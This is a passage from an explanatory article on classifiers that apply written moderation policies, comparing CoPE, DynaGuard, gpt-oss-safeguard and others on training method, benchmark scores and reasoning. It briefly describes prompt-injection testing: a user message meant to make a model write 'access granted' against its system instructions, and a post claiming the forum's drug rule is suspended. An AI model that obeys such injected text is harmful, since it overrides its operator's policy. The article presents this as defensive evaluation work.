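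Bluesky's system compares Hive's image scores with fixed thresholds and leaves rudeness, intolerance and threats to human moderators, who presumably never saw most of the random posts. Its perfect precision suggests that it rarely flags unclear cases. A platform that removed posts automatically might prefer that to Gemini's results, where nearly half the flags were wrong.

The other subsets are less useful for comparing the models. All four models reached an F1 of 0.92 on the moderated posts, but flagging every post would have given 0.91. On the near-moderated posts they scored between 0.77 and 0.83. Bluesky necessarily scored zero there, because the team had chosen posts that Bluesky hadn't labelled. No model flagged any of the safe posts. Llama Guard 4 did worse than the general-purpose model it was based on.

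### Rules that models never cite

After each verdict on the moderated posts, the team asked the model to quote the passages of the policy that supported it. Gemma never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules, and the other three models never cited about 47%. Many of the rules concern spam, impersonation or evading bans, which the nine categories don't cover, so a rule could go uncited without being useless. A model's explanation may also differ from what produced its verdict. Still, if a rule is never cited across a large sample of relevant posts, its writer has reason to check whether it is needed.

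The citations were more informative when two models disagreed. One post said that punching Nazis "should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma labelled it a threat, citing the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen labelled it safe, citing the protection for vigorous political debate. The prompt included both rules, but the policy didn't establish which took precedence. The forum's news story with a dealer's price list presents the same kind of conflict.

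People couldn't settle such cases reliably either. When two of the researchers independently chose the better decision in each disagreement between Gemma and Qwen, their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27). Where one model had chosen "rude" and the other "safe", the researchers preferred the same decision in 40% of cases. A better model would not remove this kind of disagreement, because the policy permits both readings.

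### OpenAI's advice on writing policies

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the online-safety organisation ROOST, gives practical advice on avoiding these problems. It recommends dividing a policy into four sections:

1. Instructions, which tell the model what to do and exactly how to answer.
2. Definitions of key terms.
3. Criteria that separate violating content from permitted content.
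4. Four to six short examples from both sides of the boundary.

The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which leave the model to decide when a rule applies. The policy should send truly ambiguous cases to a person and specify which rule takes precedence when rules conflict. The forum could add that an offer with contact details violates the rule even inside a news story. The output format should appear near the top of the policy and again just before the examples.

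One of the guide's sample policies, on dangerous challenges for teenagers, allows "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but prohibits "Where can I buy Benadryl to try the challenge?" Benadryl is an allergy medicine that some teenagers have taken in large doses as a dare. The two questions differ only in stated intent, so the pair shows the model not to infer a dangerous purpose from the name of the drug. The forum could pair its two versions of the leftover-pills post in the same way.

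OpenAI says the model can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but that 400–600 tokens is best. For a policy with several categories, it suggests compressing each category to 300–600 tokens. It also reports that checking several policies in one prompt causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy".

The guide attributes the 400-to-600 range to "early testing" but gives no dataset, scores or comparison, and its own sample policy on dangerous challenges is well over 600 tokens. In ModerationBench, models did better with thousands of words than with the 242-word label list. This doesn't directly contradict the guide's advice, because ModerationBench tested other models and compared more information with less, rather than a long policy with a compressed version of the same rules. Cutting a useful exception just to reach a token count would be a mistake. Shortening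 a wordy explanation of the exception is safer, since the verbose prompts did worst in Palla and colleagues' experiment. The guide itself recommends experimenting with length.

### Past decisions in place of rules

A different approach is to show the model how moderators decided earlier cases. ModerationBench tested this by keeping the label definitions and replacing the rest of the policy with Bluesky's past decisions and some safe posts. It selected the decisions either at random, by how typical they were of their category, or by how closely they resembled the post under review.

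Typical examples worked best. With them, Gemini reached an F1 of 0.59 on the random posts, close to its 0.60 with written rules. Gemma's F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.47 because, although it found 92% of the violations instead of 67%, it also produced many more false positives.

The examples most similar to the post being classified worked worst. They produced an average false-positive rate of 28.7% on random posts across ten models, compared with 13.6% for typical examples. Many of the errors were harmless posts that models labelled rude. The researchers suspect that the models were matching superficial features. The safe examples may have contributed, because they came from news outlets, universities and similar organisations. A casual post with some swearing would have had close matches among the examples labelled rude, but probably none among the safe ones.

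The examples also made labelling slower and more expensive, largely because so many contained images. Gemma ran about 6.5 times slower with examples than with the full written policy. Using typical examples raised the cost of labelling all 4,000 posts from $41 to about $113 with Gemini, and from $63 to about $2,001 with GPT‑5.6 Terra. Adding the rationale and details to the label definitions only slowed Gemma from about 61 posts a minute to 49. Examples also led Gemini to refuse more requests, up to 11.4% of the moderated posts, apparently because Google's filters blocked explicit material in the prompt.

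### A library of 40,000 precedents

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, make a stronger case for precedents. They work at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social platform also known as RedNote, and argue that the meaning of a post stays fairly stable while the line between allowed and prohibited keeps moving. Their system therefore keeps its models fixed and stores the policy as labels on past cases. It reaches a verdict in four steps:

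1. A model called NoteCap condenses the post into a structured summary, with its main claim, its topic and word-for-word excerpts of the riskiest passages.
2. A second model converts the summary into a list of numbers, so that the system can measure its similarity to past cases.
3. The system retrieves the 16 most similar cases. Each has its own similarity threshold and votes for its label only if the new post is close enough.
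4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case qualifies to vote, the post goes to a person.

When the policy changes, moderators search for the affected cases and correct their labels. Nobody has to retrain a model or rewrite a prompt.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four risk levels. They then simulated a policy change by adding four exemptions, including ones for legal information and factual accounts of one individual. The exemptions changed the correct label of 10,000 posts. The table shows precision and recall, averaged over the four risk levels. The averages for the prompted model are calculated from the paper's figures for each level.

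| | Original policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a trained classifier that also retrieves examples | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Model trained on the labels | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Prompted model without examples | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |

CaseLaw's lead over the best competing method on each measure had ranged from 1.5 to 11.8 percentage points, and it grew to between 10.7 and 18.7. However, CaseLaw's library had received the revised labels, and the paper does not specify whether the prompted model's instructions included the new exemptions or whether the team retrained the other classifiers. The comparison therefore shows that correcting the library works, but not that it works better than correcting a written rule. The benchmark is also the company's own.

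The method depends heavily on labels, although Lu and colleagues call it "training-free". The library contained 40,000 posts labelled under the target policy, and setting the similarity thresholds took another 5,000. The team also trained NoteCap on 100,000 posts annotated with summaries but not verdicts. If the policy change affected the library in proportion, moderators had to correct about 8,000 cases. Average F1 fell from 83.8% with 40,000 cases in the library to 72.3% with 5,000 and 64.0% with 1,000. It also fell to 69.3% when the largest category had eight times as many cases as the smallest, so a platform can't just fill the library with whatever its moderators happen to see.

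Similar precedents helped in CaseLaw but hurt in ModerationBench, possibly because CaseLaw's library included safe posts of the same kind as the violations and its thresholds excluded weak matches from the vote. In ModerationBench, the prompt contained the ten closest posts for every category, even if none was very close.

A case library could be a practical way to handle shifting boundaries for a large platform whose moderators already label thousands of posts. A small forum is unlikely to have enough cases, and even a large library helps little when a rule is extended to something new, such as nicotine vapes. A prompted model could apply the rule's new wording to the next post.

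## Training one model to apply many different policies

Rewriting a rule only helps if the model's verdicts depend on the rule's wording, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a developer labels 10,000 posts under the forum's drug rule and trains a model on them, with the rule at the top of every example. Because the rule is always the same, it doesn't help the model predict which label a post has. The model can get every label right by learning what drug adverts look like, and it would do just as well without the rule. Nobody would notice that the model was ignoring the rule until the forum changed its policy.

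*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI security lab, describes this as a shortcut from surface patterns in the content to fixed labels, and warns that placing a new policy in the prompt may not change the model's judgement. The shortcut can work across many policies because they overlap a lot. Most prohibit death threats and allow recipes, so a model that has learned what people usually consider harmful can score well without using any policy.

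### Why contradictory labels make the policy matter

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, give the standard training objective for a model that judges content *x* under rules *r*, where *y* is the correct label. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss, averaged over all the examples:

loss = −log *P*(*y* | *r*, *x*)

*P*(*y* | *r*, *x*) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.95 produces a loss of 0.05, a probability of 0.5 produces 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 produces 3.00, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

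To see how the choice of examples affects what the model learns, compare the forum's rule (version A) with a version B that reverses it:

> Do not ask or answer health questions about controlled drugs. You may post anything else about drugs, including offers to buy, sell or trade them.

| Post | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| "Selling my leftover oxycodone, message me." | violates | allowed |
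| "Can I drink while I'm taking the diazepam my doctor prescribed?" | allowed | violates |

No sensible forum would adopt version B, but a training policy only has to give clear answers, not wise ones.

A model that ignores the policy must give the oxycodone post the same probability of violating, *p*, under both versions. Its average loss on the two examples is −½ log *p* − ½ log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.69. If the model has learned that drug sales are harmful and sets *p* at 0.95, its average loss rises to 1.52. A model that uses the policy can give the correct label a probability of 0.95 under both versions, which reduces the average loss to 0.05.

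Training pushes a model to use the written policy when policies disagree about the same post, but adding more policies may not create much disagreement. Suppose the training data include ten policies and nine of them prohibit a certain post. A model that ignores the policies can set *p*, its predicted probability that the post is prohibited, at 0.9. It will be right nine times out of ten, with an average loss of only 0.33.

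A model trained on contradictory labels could also take another shortcut. If the training data contain only versions A and B, the model could tell them apart by the word "health" and memorise a set of answers for each. It would then fail on a version C. To prevent this, developers need to train the model on many policies in varied wording and test it on policies that it didn't see in training.

### How CoPE's training policies contradict each other

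Chakrabarti and colleagues call their approach "contradictory example training". They used it to turn Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, into CoPE, which takes a policy and a text and answers with a single token, 0 or 1. For each of their seven subjects, they built the training data in four steps:

1. They wrote a seed policy of medium strictness. Such a policy usually has many prohibitions and many exceptions, so there is plenty to change.
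2. They wrote four more versions, ranging from very permissive to very strict, by adding, removing, widening or narrowing prohibitions and exceptions.
3. For some subjects, they made three to five small variants of each of the five policies by removing individual definitions or subcategories. For example, they took one group off a hate speech policy's list of protected groups.
4. They labelled the same content under the different versions and combined the results into one dataset, in which every example consists of a policy, a text and a label.

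A subject that went through all four steps ended up with about 15 to 25 policies. For the forum's subject, a strict version might prohibit naming any controlled drug, and a permissive one might prohibit only adverts that state a price. The oxycodone post breaks the strict version but not the permissive one. A small variant might remove the word "trade" from the forum's rule, which would allow offers to swap tablets and leave every other verdict unchanged.

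In step 2, the team phrased the five main policies differently, even where the ideas were similar. In step 3, they left the wording of the small variants otherwise unchanged, so a few deleted words might be the only difference between two policies that give opposite labels. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a similarly fine distinction for AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. If an agent tries a prohibited operation and the call fails, it has broken a ban on attempting the operation but not a ban on completing it.

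Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that a model trained on extreme policies learns to apply any policy in between. This is plausible for strictness, which is roughly a single scale, but less obvious for a rule with an unfamiliar kind of exception, because such a rule may not lie between any two training policies.

### Binocular labelling

Contradictory labels teach a model to use the policy only if each label follows from the policy's text. Under a vague rule such as "prohibit offensive content about protected groups", the model can still get by on a general sense of what is offensive. The CoPE team therefore needed policies that gave one answer per post, as well as a large number of labels under each. They developed a procedure called binocular labelling to produce both:

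1. A person writes the policy.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and people correct any awkward phrasing.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT‑4, labels the same posts twice, once under each wording.
4. People review only the posts that received different labels and choose the label that is truer to the original policy.
5. They revise the policy to remove the ambiguities they found, then repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

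Suppose a forum's rule against offers to "buy, sell or trade" drugs is reworded to ban offers to "obtain, supply or exchange" them. A member posts "Free codeine, collect from my porch." The classifier allows the post under the original wording, because nobody is selling anything, but flags it under the new wording, because giving something away is a way of supplying it. The different results show the policy writer that the rule needs to specify whether it covers gifts.

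The team can measure agreement with F1 using either set of labels as the reference, because exchanging the sets only swaps precision and recall, which leaves F1 unchanged. In an invented example with 1,000 posts, the tool flags 180 under both wordings, 20 only under the original and 15 only under the rewording. F1 is then 360 / (360 + 20 + 15), or 0.91, and people have to read the 35 posts whose labels differ instead of all 1,000.

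The procedure makes good use of language models' sensitivity to wording, which is usually a problem, but it can't detect mistakes that the tool makes under both wordings. If the tool wrongly treats every mention of a pharmacy as an offer, the two labels will agree and nobody will review them. The 0.9 threshold measures how consistently one tool interprets the policy, not how often it is right. People would also need to check a random sample of posts where the labels agree.

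### How CoPE compared with larger models

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on texts and policy variants kept out of training, and on Ethos, a public hate speech dataset. GPT‑4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 received the policies in their prompts. The figures are F1 scores in per cent.

| | CoPE | GPT‑4o | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 74 |
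| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | 49 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 |

CoPE matched or beat GPT‑4o on every test set in the table, and the team estimates that it is about 1% of GPT‑4o's size. However, the two lead authors work at Zentropi, which sells access to CoPE, and every test set except Ethos is internal. The team built the internal labels starting from its own policies and the GPT‑4-based tool, so they are the kind of labels CoPE was trained on. On Ethos, CoPE tied with GPT‑4o. The large gap on harassment is mostly due to GPT‑4o's very low recall, which put its score below even Llama 3.1's. Harassment was also CoPE's lowest score.

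Newer results show a smaller advantage. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the May 2026 model card for CoPE's successor, uses a relabelled internal test set with policies that were not in the training data. CoPE-B is based on a version of Google's Gemma 4. The card also includes results for the same Gemma model without Zentropi's training, and the comparison gives a rough estimate of what the training added. The figures are again F1 in per cent.

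| | CoPE-B | Gemma 4 without the training | GPT‑5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic speech | 80 | 65 | 58 |
| Violence | 75 | 63 | 66 |
| Self-harm | 93 | 84 | 93 |
| Harassment | 72 | 65 | 74 |
| Hate speech | 87 | 86 | 91 |
| Drugs | 76 | 81 | 76 |
| Sexual content | 81 | 87 | 88 |
| Average | 81 | 76 | 78 |

The training added five points on average. It helped most on toxic speech, which CoPE's developers define narrowly as incivility towards other people in the conversation. GPT‑5.4 found every violation of that policy, but only 41% of its flags were correct, which suggests it was applying a broader, everyday idea of toxicity. A classifier that follows written definitions should do well on this kind of policy. CoPE-B may also have benefited from training on other policies by the same writers, and the averages alone don't show how much each effect contributed.

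On drugs, the forum's subject, CoPE-B scored lower than the untrained Gemma model. The card's recall figures for drugs are all consistent with a test set of about 30 violations, so CoPE-B's lower recall amounts to about two posts, which is weak evidence of which model is better. The original CoPE scored 81% on hate speech in the new test, ten points below the 2025 figure. ROOST, which distributes CoPE-B through its model community, says that safety models lack reliable benchmarks and that models that accept any policy are even harder to compare.

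### DynaGuard's 40,000 policies

CoPE's training policies all concern harmful content. Hoover and colleagues wanted a classifier that could enforce any rule a company might give its chatbot. They cite the case of Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered. No standard list of harms includes offering a refund. Their dataset, DynaBench, has rules such as "Do not give discounts" and "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days". The team built the training set in four steps:

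1. Writers produced about 500 rules by hand. With the help of several language models, the team expanded these to 5,000 and removed ambiguous or badly written ones.
2. The team combined related rules into policies, most of which had only a few rules, though some had dozens. A language model then reworded the rules, which brought the total to 40,000 policies.
3. Language models wrote conversations between an invented customer and an invented company's chatbot. The instructions specified whether the chatbot should break the rules and whether the customer should try to trick it into doing so.
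4. GPT‑4o labelled each conversation one rule at a time. A conversation violates the policy if it violates at least one rule.

A language model may make mistakes when it applies a policy with 40 rules in a single call, but still judge each rule well on its own. Labelling one rule at a time can therefore produce correct answers that the labeller might otherwise miss. The classifier learns to give the combined verdict directly.

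During development, people reviewed 40 examples in each of four rounds and improved the process until at least 90% of the labels matched their own. Later, three annotators checked 743 finished training examples, chosen to be harder than average, and agreed with 92.6% of the labels (kappa = 0.85). The separate test set of 543 conversations uses no rules from the training set, and people wrote a short description of each scenario. In a sample of 25 test conversations, the annotators always agreed with one another and disagreed with the official label once.

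DynaGuard is a family of Qwen3 models trained on a mixture of DynaBench and four public safety datasets, which the team converted into policies such as "Do not print harmful content". The next table gives F1 scores, in per cent, on DynaBench and averaged over six conventional safety benchmarks.

| | DynaBench | Safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard (8 billion parameters) | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| GPT‑4o-mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
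| Qwen3 (8 billion), before training | 60.7 | 68.8 |
| WildGuard | 20.9 | 80.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |

DynaGuard scored 72.5% on DynaBench without writing out its reasoning, about the same as when it did. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which have fixed harm categories, did well on conventional safety tests but very badly on DynaBench.

DynaGuard's 60-point lead over Llama Guard is less informative than it looks. The team tested Llama Guard by adding the entire policy as a fifteenth category, "Policy Violations", after 14 ordinary harm categories. Llama Guard's training hadn't prepared it for rules about discounts or response length, so its failure on them doesn't show how it would handle a modified rule about drugs. A fairer comparison is with the model DynaGuard started from, which it beat by 12.4 points. It beat GPT‑4o-mini by 3 points.

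### What the choice of training data changed

Hoover and colleagues also trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 on different data while keeping the rest of the training setup the same. The first three trained versions below used the same number of examples. The scores are F1 in per cent. WildGuard is also the name of a safety benchmark.

| Training data | WildGuard | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
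| Safety datasets only | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench only | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Half of each, with twice as many examples in the first training stage | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Training on safety data nearly doubled the model's score on harmful content but added less than seven points on DynaBench. Training on DynaBench alone raised both scores considerably, with a 27-point gain on WildGuard, even though its rules didn't follow any list of harms. Learning to apply varied rules seems to help with harmful content much more than learning about harmful content helps with new rules. Some of the improvement on DynaBench probably comes from familiarity with its style, because the same team produced the training and test conversations.

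Despite high average scores, the eight-billion-parameter DynaGuard had some serious weaknesses. It got 60.7% of test cases wrong when they centred on rules with several clauses, 53.4% when they required counting and 73.4% when they depended on factual knowledge, compared with only 1.4% for industry-specific policies. The errors on rules with several clauses are a concern for content moderation, where a typical rule has a prohibition, a condition and one or more exceptions.

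DynaBench's policies vary, but its team wrote each conversation for a particular policy and, unlike CoPE's team, doesn't describe relabelling it under an opposing one. A model trained on this data can therefore rely on clues in the conversation, such as a customer's trick that appears to work, without checking which rule the chatbot broke. This could help explain why, in *LPG* (2026), DynaGuard changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases after the researchers removed the violated rules.

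### Training directly on changed verdicts

Later projects have put more emphasis on relabelling the same content under changed rules. *SingGuard* edits existing rules by widening their scope, adding exemptions or changing the evidence they require, then labels each item again under the edited rule. Edits that leave the verdict the same are useful too, because a model trained only on edits that changed it could learn to reverse its answer whenever a rule looked unusual. Under changing policies, the trained model's accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for its base model.

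Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, added a second term to the training objective for a classifier of images. The usual loss scores each example separately, so it never compares the model's answers to the same image under two policies. The new term does. Let *s*⁺ be the model's score for "unsafe" under a policy that prohibits the image and *s*⁻ its score under one that allows it:

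pair loss = max(0, *m* − (*s*⁺ − *s*⁻))

The loss is zero once *s*⁺ exceeds *s*⁻ by at least the margin *m*. If *m* is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the loss is 0.5, and training will push the scores further apart. If the model raises its scores just because the image looks alarming, both scores rise equally and the loss doesn't fall. Song and colleagues report that these matched pairs were essential in their experiments.

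They also found an easy way to obtain contradictory labels. Three models described each image by answering factual questions, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting. A program then applied each policy to the majority answers. When a policy changes, the program can recompute the labels, but only if the new rules depend on facts the models have already recorded.

The results show that a classifier can depend heavily on the policies in its training data. The seven-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 86.8% on policies from the families it trained on, but 67.0% on new policy definitions. On those new definitions, the model it started from scored 12.1%, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a general-purpose Google model without this training, scored 74.2%. Gemini did better on the new policies than on the familiar ones, so the new policies weren't simply harder.

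*UniGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for text. Adding policies from one benchmark's training set to a small classifier's training data raised the classifier's score on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26 but hardly changed its score on DynaBench.

### Labels under other policies and rules with one answer

These models need many labels made under other policies. DynaBench alone has about 61,500 labelled training conversations. Labelling with a language model makes this affordable, but the classifier can learn the labeller's mistakes in interpreting a policy. The forum may still want some labels under its own rule. CoPE-B did worse than its predecessor on sexual content, and Zentropi advises operators working in that area to adjust the policy until it fits a trusted set of their own labelled examples. It also advises against relying on the model for high-stakes decisions unless operators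 have labelled examples or human review.

Training also requires policies clear enough to give each post one correct label, which limits the kinds of rule the model learns to apply. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out criteria that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, and they acknowledge that highly subjective categories may never reach an agreement of 0.9. The forum's rewritten rule suits this training better than the original because it depends on features visible in the post instead of a guess about the writer's intentions.

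CoPE's developers write in *AI is removing bottlenecks to effective content moderation at scale* (Tech Policy Press) that the new bottleneck is drafting instructions that are clear, easy to follow and true to what the operator wants. Some rules are hard to write this way. If the forum wanted to ban questions asked in bad faith, it would have to either list the visible signs of bad faith and accept that some sincere members would show them too, or leave those posts to a volunteer.

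## Reasoning through the policy before giving a verdict

CoPE and Shieldstral answer with a single token, so they have to find the relevant rule, interpret the post and allow for exceptions before they write anything. A reasoning classifier writes out these steps before giving its verdict. Everything it has written is input for the next token, so it can build on an intermediate conclusion such as "this could be a question or an offer".

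### A trace for the leftover-pills post

Developers call the written steps a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A good trace finds the rules that could apply, applies them to the content, checks the exceptions and then decides. This invented example applies the forum's rewritten rule to "How do I get rid of leftover pills?":

> 1. Two parts of the policy could apply: the ban on offering controlled drugs to other people, and the permission to ask how to dispose of medicines.
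> 2. "Get rid of" could mean throwing the pills away or passing them on, and the post doesn't make clear which.
> 3. Under the policy's tie-break, a post that could be either is an offer if it includes a price, a proposed swap or an invitation to get in touch. This post includes none of these.
> 4. The post therefore counts as a disposal question and is allowed.

Under the forum's original rule, the model would have no tie-break to apply in step 3. It would have to guess what the writer meant, and might guess differently on another run. A moderator could at least see from the trace where the policy gave no guidance.

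To teach DynaGuard to reason, Hoover and colleagues included traces in a third of the examples in its first training stage. For these, the model had to produce both the trace *t* and the label *y* from the rules *r* and the content *x*:

loss = −log *P*(*t*, *y* | *r*, *x*) = −log *P*(*t* | *r*, *x*) − log *P*(*y* | *r*, *x*, *t*)

The first term on the right trains the model to write the trace. The second trains it to give the correct label from the rules, the content and the trace. Because the other examples had only labels, the finished model can give a label with or without writing a trace first. The operator chooses by starting the model's answer with one of two markers.

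A reasoning trace can make the classifier's score less useful. Once the model has written "the post counts as a disposal question", it will almost certainly answer "allowed", so the score will be close to 0 even though the post was ambiguous. A forum that wants to send doubtful posts to a volunteer could run the model several times and check whether the verdicts differ, but each run takes more compute.

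### gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner

The best-known openly available reasoning classifier is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in two sizes in October 2025. According to OpenAI's model card, the larger has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, and it fits on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. The smaller has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion for each token.

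OpenAI made both by further training gpt-oss, its open general-purpose models, which already reason before answering. It describes them as an open version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, an internal model it trained with reinforcement learning on experts' judgements. Neither the announcement nor the technical report gives the number of training examples or the policies they came from.

The operator puts the policy in the system message, which carries the operator's instructions, and the content in the user message. The content must be text. The model writes its reasoning in one channel and its verdict in another, so the forum's program can read the verdict without searching the reasoning. OpenAI's user guide suggests three kinds of output: a bare 0 or 1, a verdict with the category violated, or a fuller record with rule numbers, a confidence level and a short rationale. The guide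 claims that asking for a rationale makes the model reason more carefully, but reports no measurements. Operators can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, with medium as the default.

Keeping the policy and the post in separate messages should make it harder for a seller to fool the classifier with a line claiming that the forum has suspended its drug rule, but the protection is far from complete. One test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) used a user message designed to make the model write "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, compared with 78.0% and 63.9% for the gpt-oss models they came from. OpenAI tested them as chatbots, which is not their intended use, so the rates may differ when they classify posts.

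The same report compares six models on three classification tests: an internal test that puts several policies in one prompt, OpenAI's moderation set, and ToxicChat. All figures are percentages.

| | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
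| GPT‑5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

An accuracy of 46.3% understates how often the model applies each policy correctly, because an item counts as correct only if the model gives the right label under every policy in the prompt. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right on 48% of items (0.9⁷). OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If there were seven, and errors were independent, the larger model's score would correspond to about 90% accuracy per policy and its base model's to about 85%. Errors are unlikely to be independent, though, since a post that is hard to interpret under one policy is often hard under another.

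The specialised training raised multi-policy accuracy by 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one. On the public sets, it raised F1 by between 2.5 and 4.2 points. The gains may be smaller there because the public sets, and ToxicChat in particular, depend less on the details of a policy. OpenAI tested ToxicChat with a short prompt. For the moderation set, it used its current internal policies and adapted one because it had changed since the set was labelled.

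Both small models beat GPT‑5-thinking on the multi-policy test, a result OpenAI called "especially surprising", but they were trained specifically for this kind of task, and outsiders can't examine the test. On ToxicChat, GPT‑5-thinking did slightly better than both. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because all six models reason. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

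OpenAI does not appear to have released a successor to gpt-oss-safeguard. Its teen-safety policies, published in March 2026, were written for that model. A newer moderation tool, covered in Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, detects one kind of illegal image and is not a general model for applying written policies.

### What the reasoning itself adds

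To measure the effect of reasoning in training, Hoover and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 with two different recipes based on DynaBench. The first used 40,000 examples with labels alone. The second used 40,000 examples with labels and reasoning traces, followed by reinforcement learning on 11,000 more. The scores are F1 in per cent.

| | WildGuard | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 26.7 |
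| Labels only | 53.2 | 75.9 |
| Labels, traces and reinforcement learning | 68.0 | 75.4 |

The second recipe raised the score on WildGuard, a test of conventional harms, by almost 15 points but made no real difference on DynaBench. Labels alone may have been enough for rules and conversations in a familiar style, while reasoning helped the model apply what it had learned to a different kind of test. However, the recipes also differ in their reinforcement learning, so the reasoning traces may not account for the whole gain.

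Turning reasoning on in a finished model has a smaller effect. The eight-billion-parameter DynaGuard averaged 79.7% across seven benchmarks with reasoning and 78.4% without. Reasoning can lower scores if the model was trained to reason about something else. GuardReasoner, a classifier trained to reason about conventional harms, improved from 75.1% to 81.5% on the safety benchmarks when it wrote out its reasoning, but its DynaBench score fell from 51.1% to 22.0%. One explanation is that its reasoning addressed whether a conversation was harmful, not whether it broke a rule about discounts or returns.

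Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, also found that reasoning first gave no benefit on average. Their classifier, from the chip company Nvidia, has four billion parameters and accepts an image and a custom policy along with the text. In direct mode it returns only the verdict and, if asked, the violated categories. In reasoning mode it first writes a short reasoning trace. It was trained to do this partly on traces that a much larger Qwen model wrote and another model shortened.

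The two modes had the same average F1 on custom policies, 0.85, but not on individual tests:

| | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Finance policies | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Tax policies | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Prompt-injection policies | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Games scenario | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Public prosecutor scenario | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Book publisher scenario | 0.81 | 0.82 |
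| Language-learning scenario | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film scenario | 0.86 | 0.73 |

A forum would therefore need to test both modes on its own policy. The direct mode is much cheaper to run at scale. It averaged 33 milliseconds per complete answer on custom-policy text when an H100 handled one request at a time. Singh and colleagues recommend the direct mode for fast filtering and reserve reasoning for audits and policy reviews.

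More reasoning is not always better. *AdaGuard*, a paper from the bank Capital One, tested the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model at each reasoning effort level on five public safety benchmarks and one synthetic test of new policies. The table gives the average F1 across all six tests, along with the time and output length per item.

| | F1 (%) | Seconds | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 90.5 | 8.1 | 199 |
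| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 90.0 | 22.1 | 570 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 82.0 | 63.0 | 1,600 |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | 90.3 | 3.9 | 121 |

High effort took almost eight times as long as low effort and scored 8.5 points lower. The test set-up could be the cause if, for example, a limit on output length cut off some long traces before the verdict and those items were counted as errors. OpenAI's guide recommends leaving plenty of room for output and saving time by choosing low effort instead of a tight limit. But even medium effort brought no gain over low. Gemma 4, a general-purpose model, did about as well in less than half the time. Most of these benchmarks test for general harms, so the results don't rule out a benefit from higher effort on policies with many interacting exceptions.

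### LPG's reasoning without words

If reasoning helps mainly by giving a model more steps of computation, the model may not need to write its reasoning as readable text. *LPG* tests this with a four-billion-parameter classifier that does most of its reasoning in "latent tokens". Normally, a language model turns its internal state into a word, then converts that word back into numbers for the next step. For each latent token, the classifier instead passes its internal state through a small learned transformation and uses the result directly as the next input.

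The method starts with a teacher model that reasons in text in three stages. It infers the user's intent, identifies the relevant rules, and gives a verdict with the numbers of any violated rules. The student model replaces the first two stages with ten latent tokens, four for the intent and six for the rules. It still writes the verdict as text, such as "unsafe, policy 3".

Three training signals shape the student's latent tokens:

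- The student must give the correct verdict and rule numbers.
- Its internal state at the start of the verdict must resemble the teacher's at the same point. Removing this requirement cost almost 20 points of accuracy on one benchmark, more than removing any other.
- The same language model must be able to reconstruct a summary of each stage from its latent tokens, which encourages them to carry the relevant meaning.

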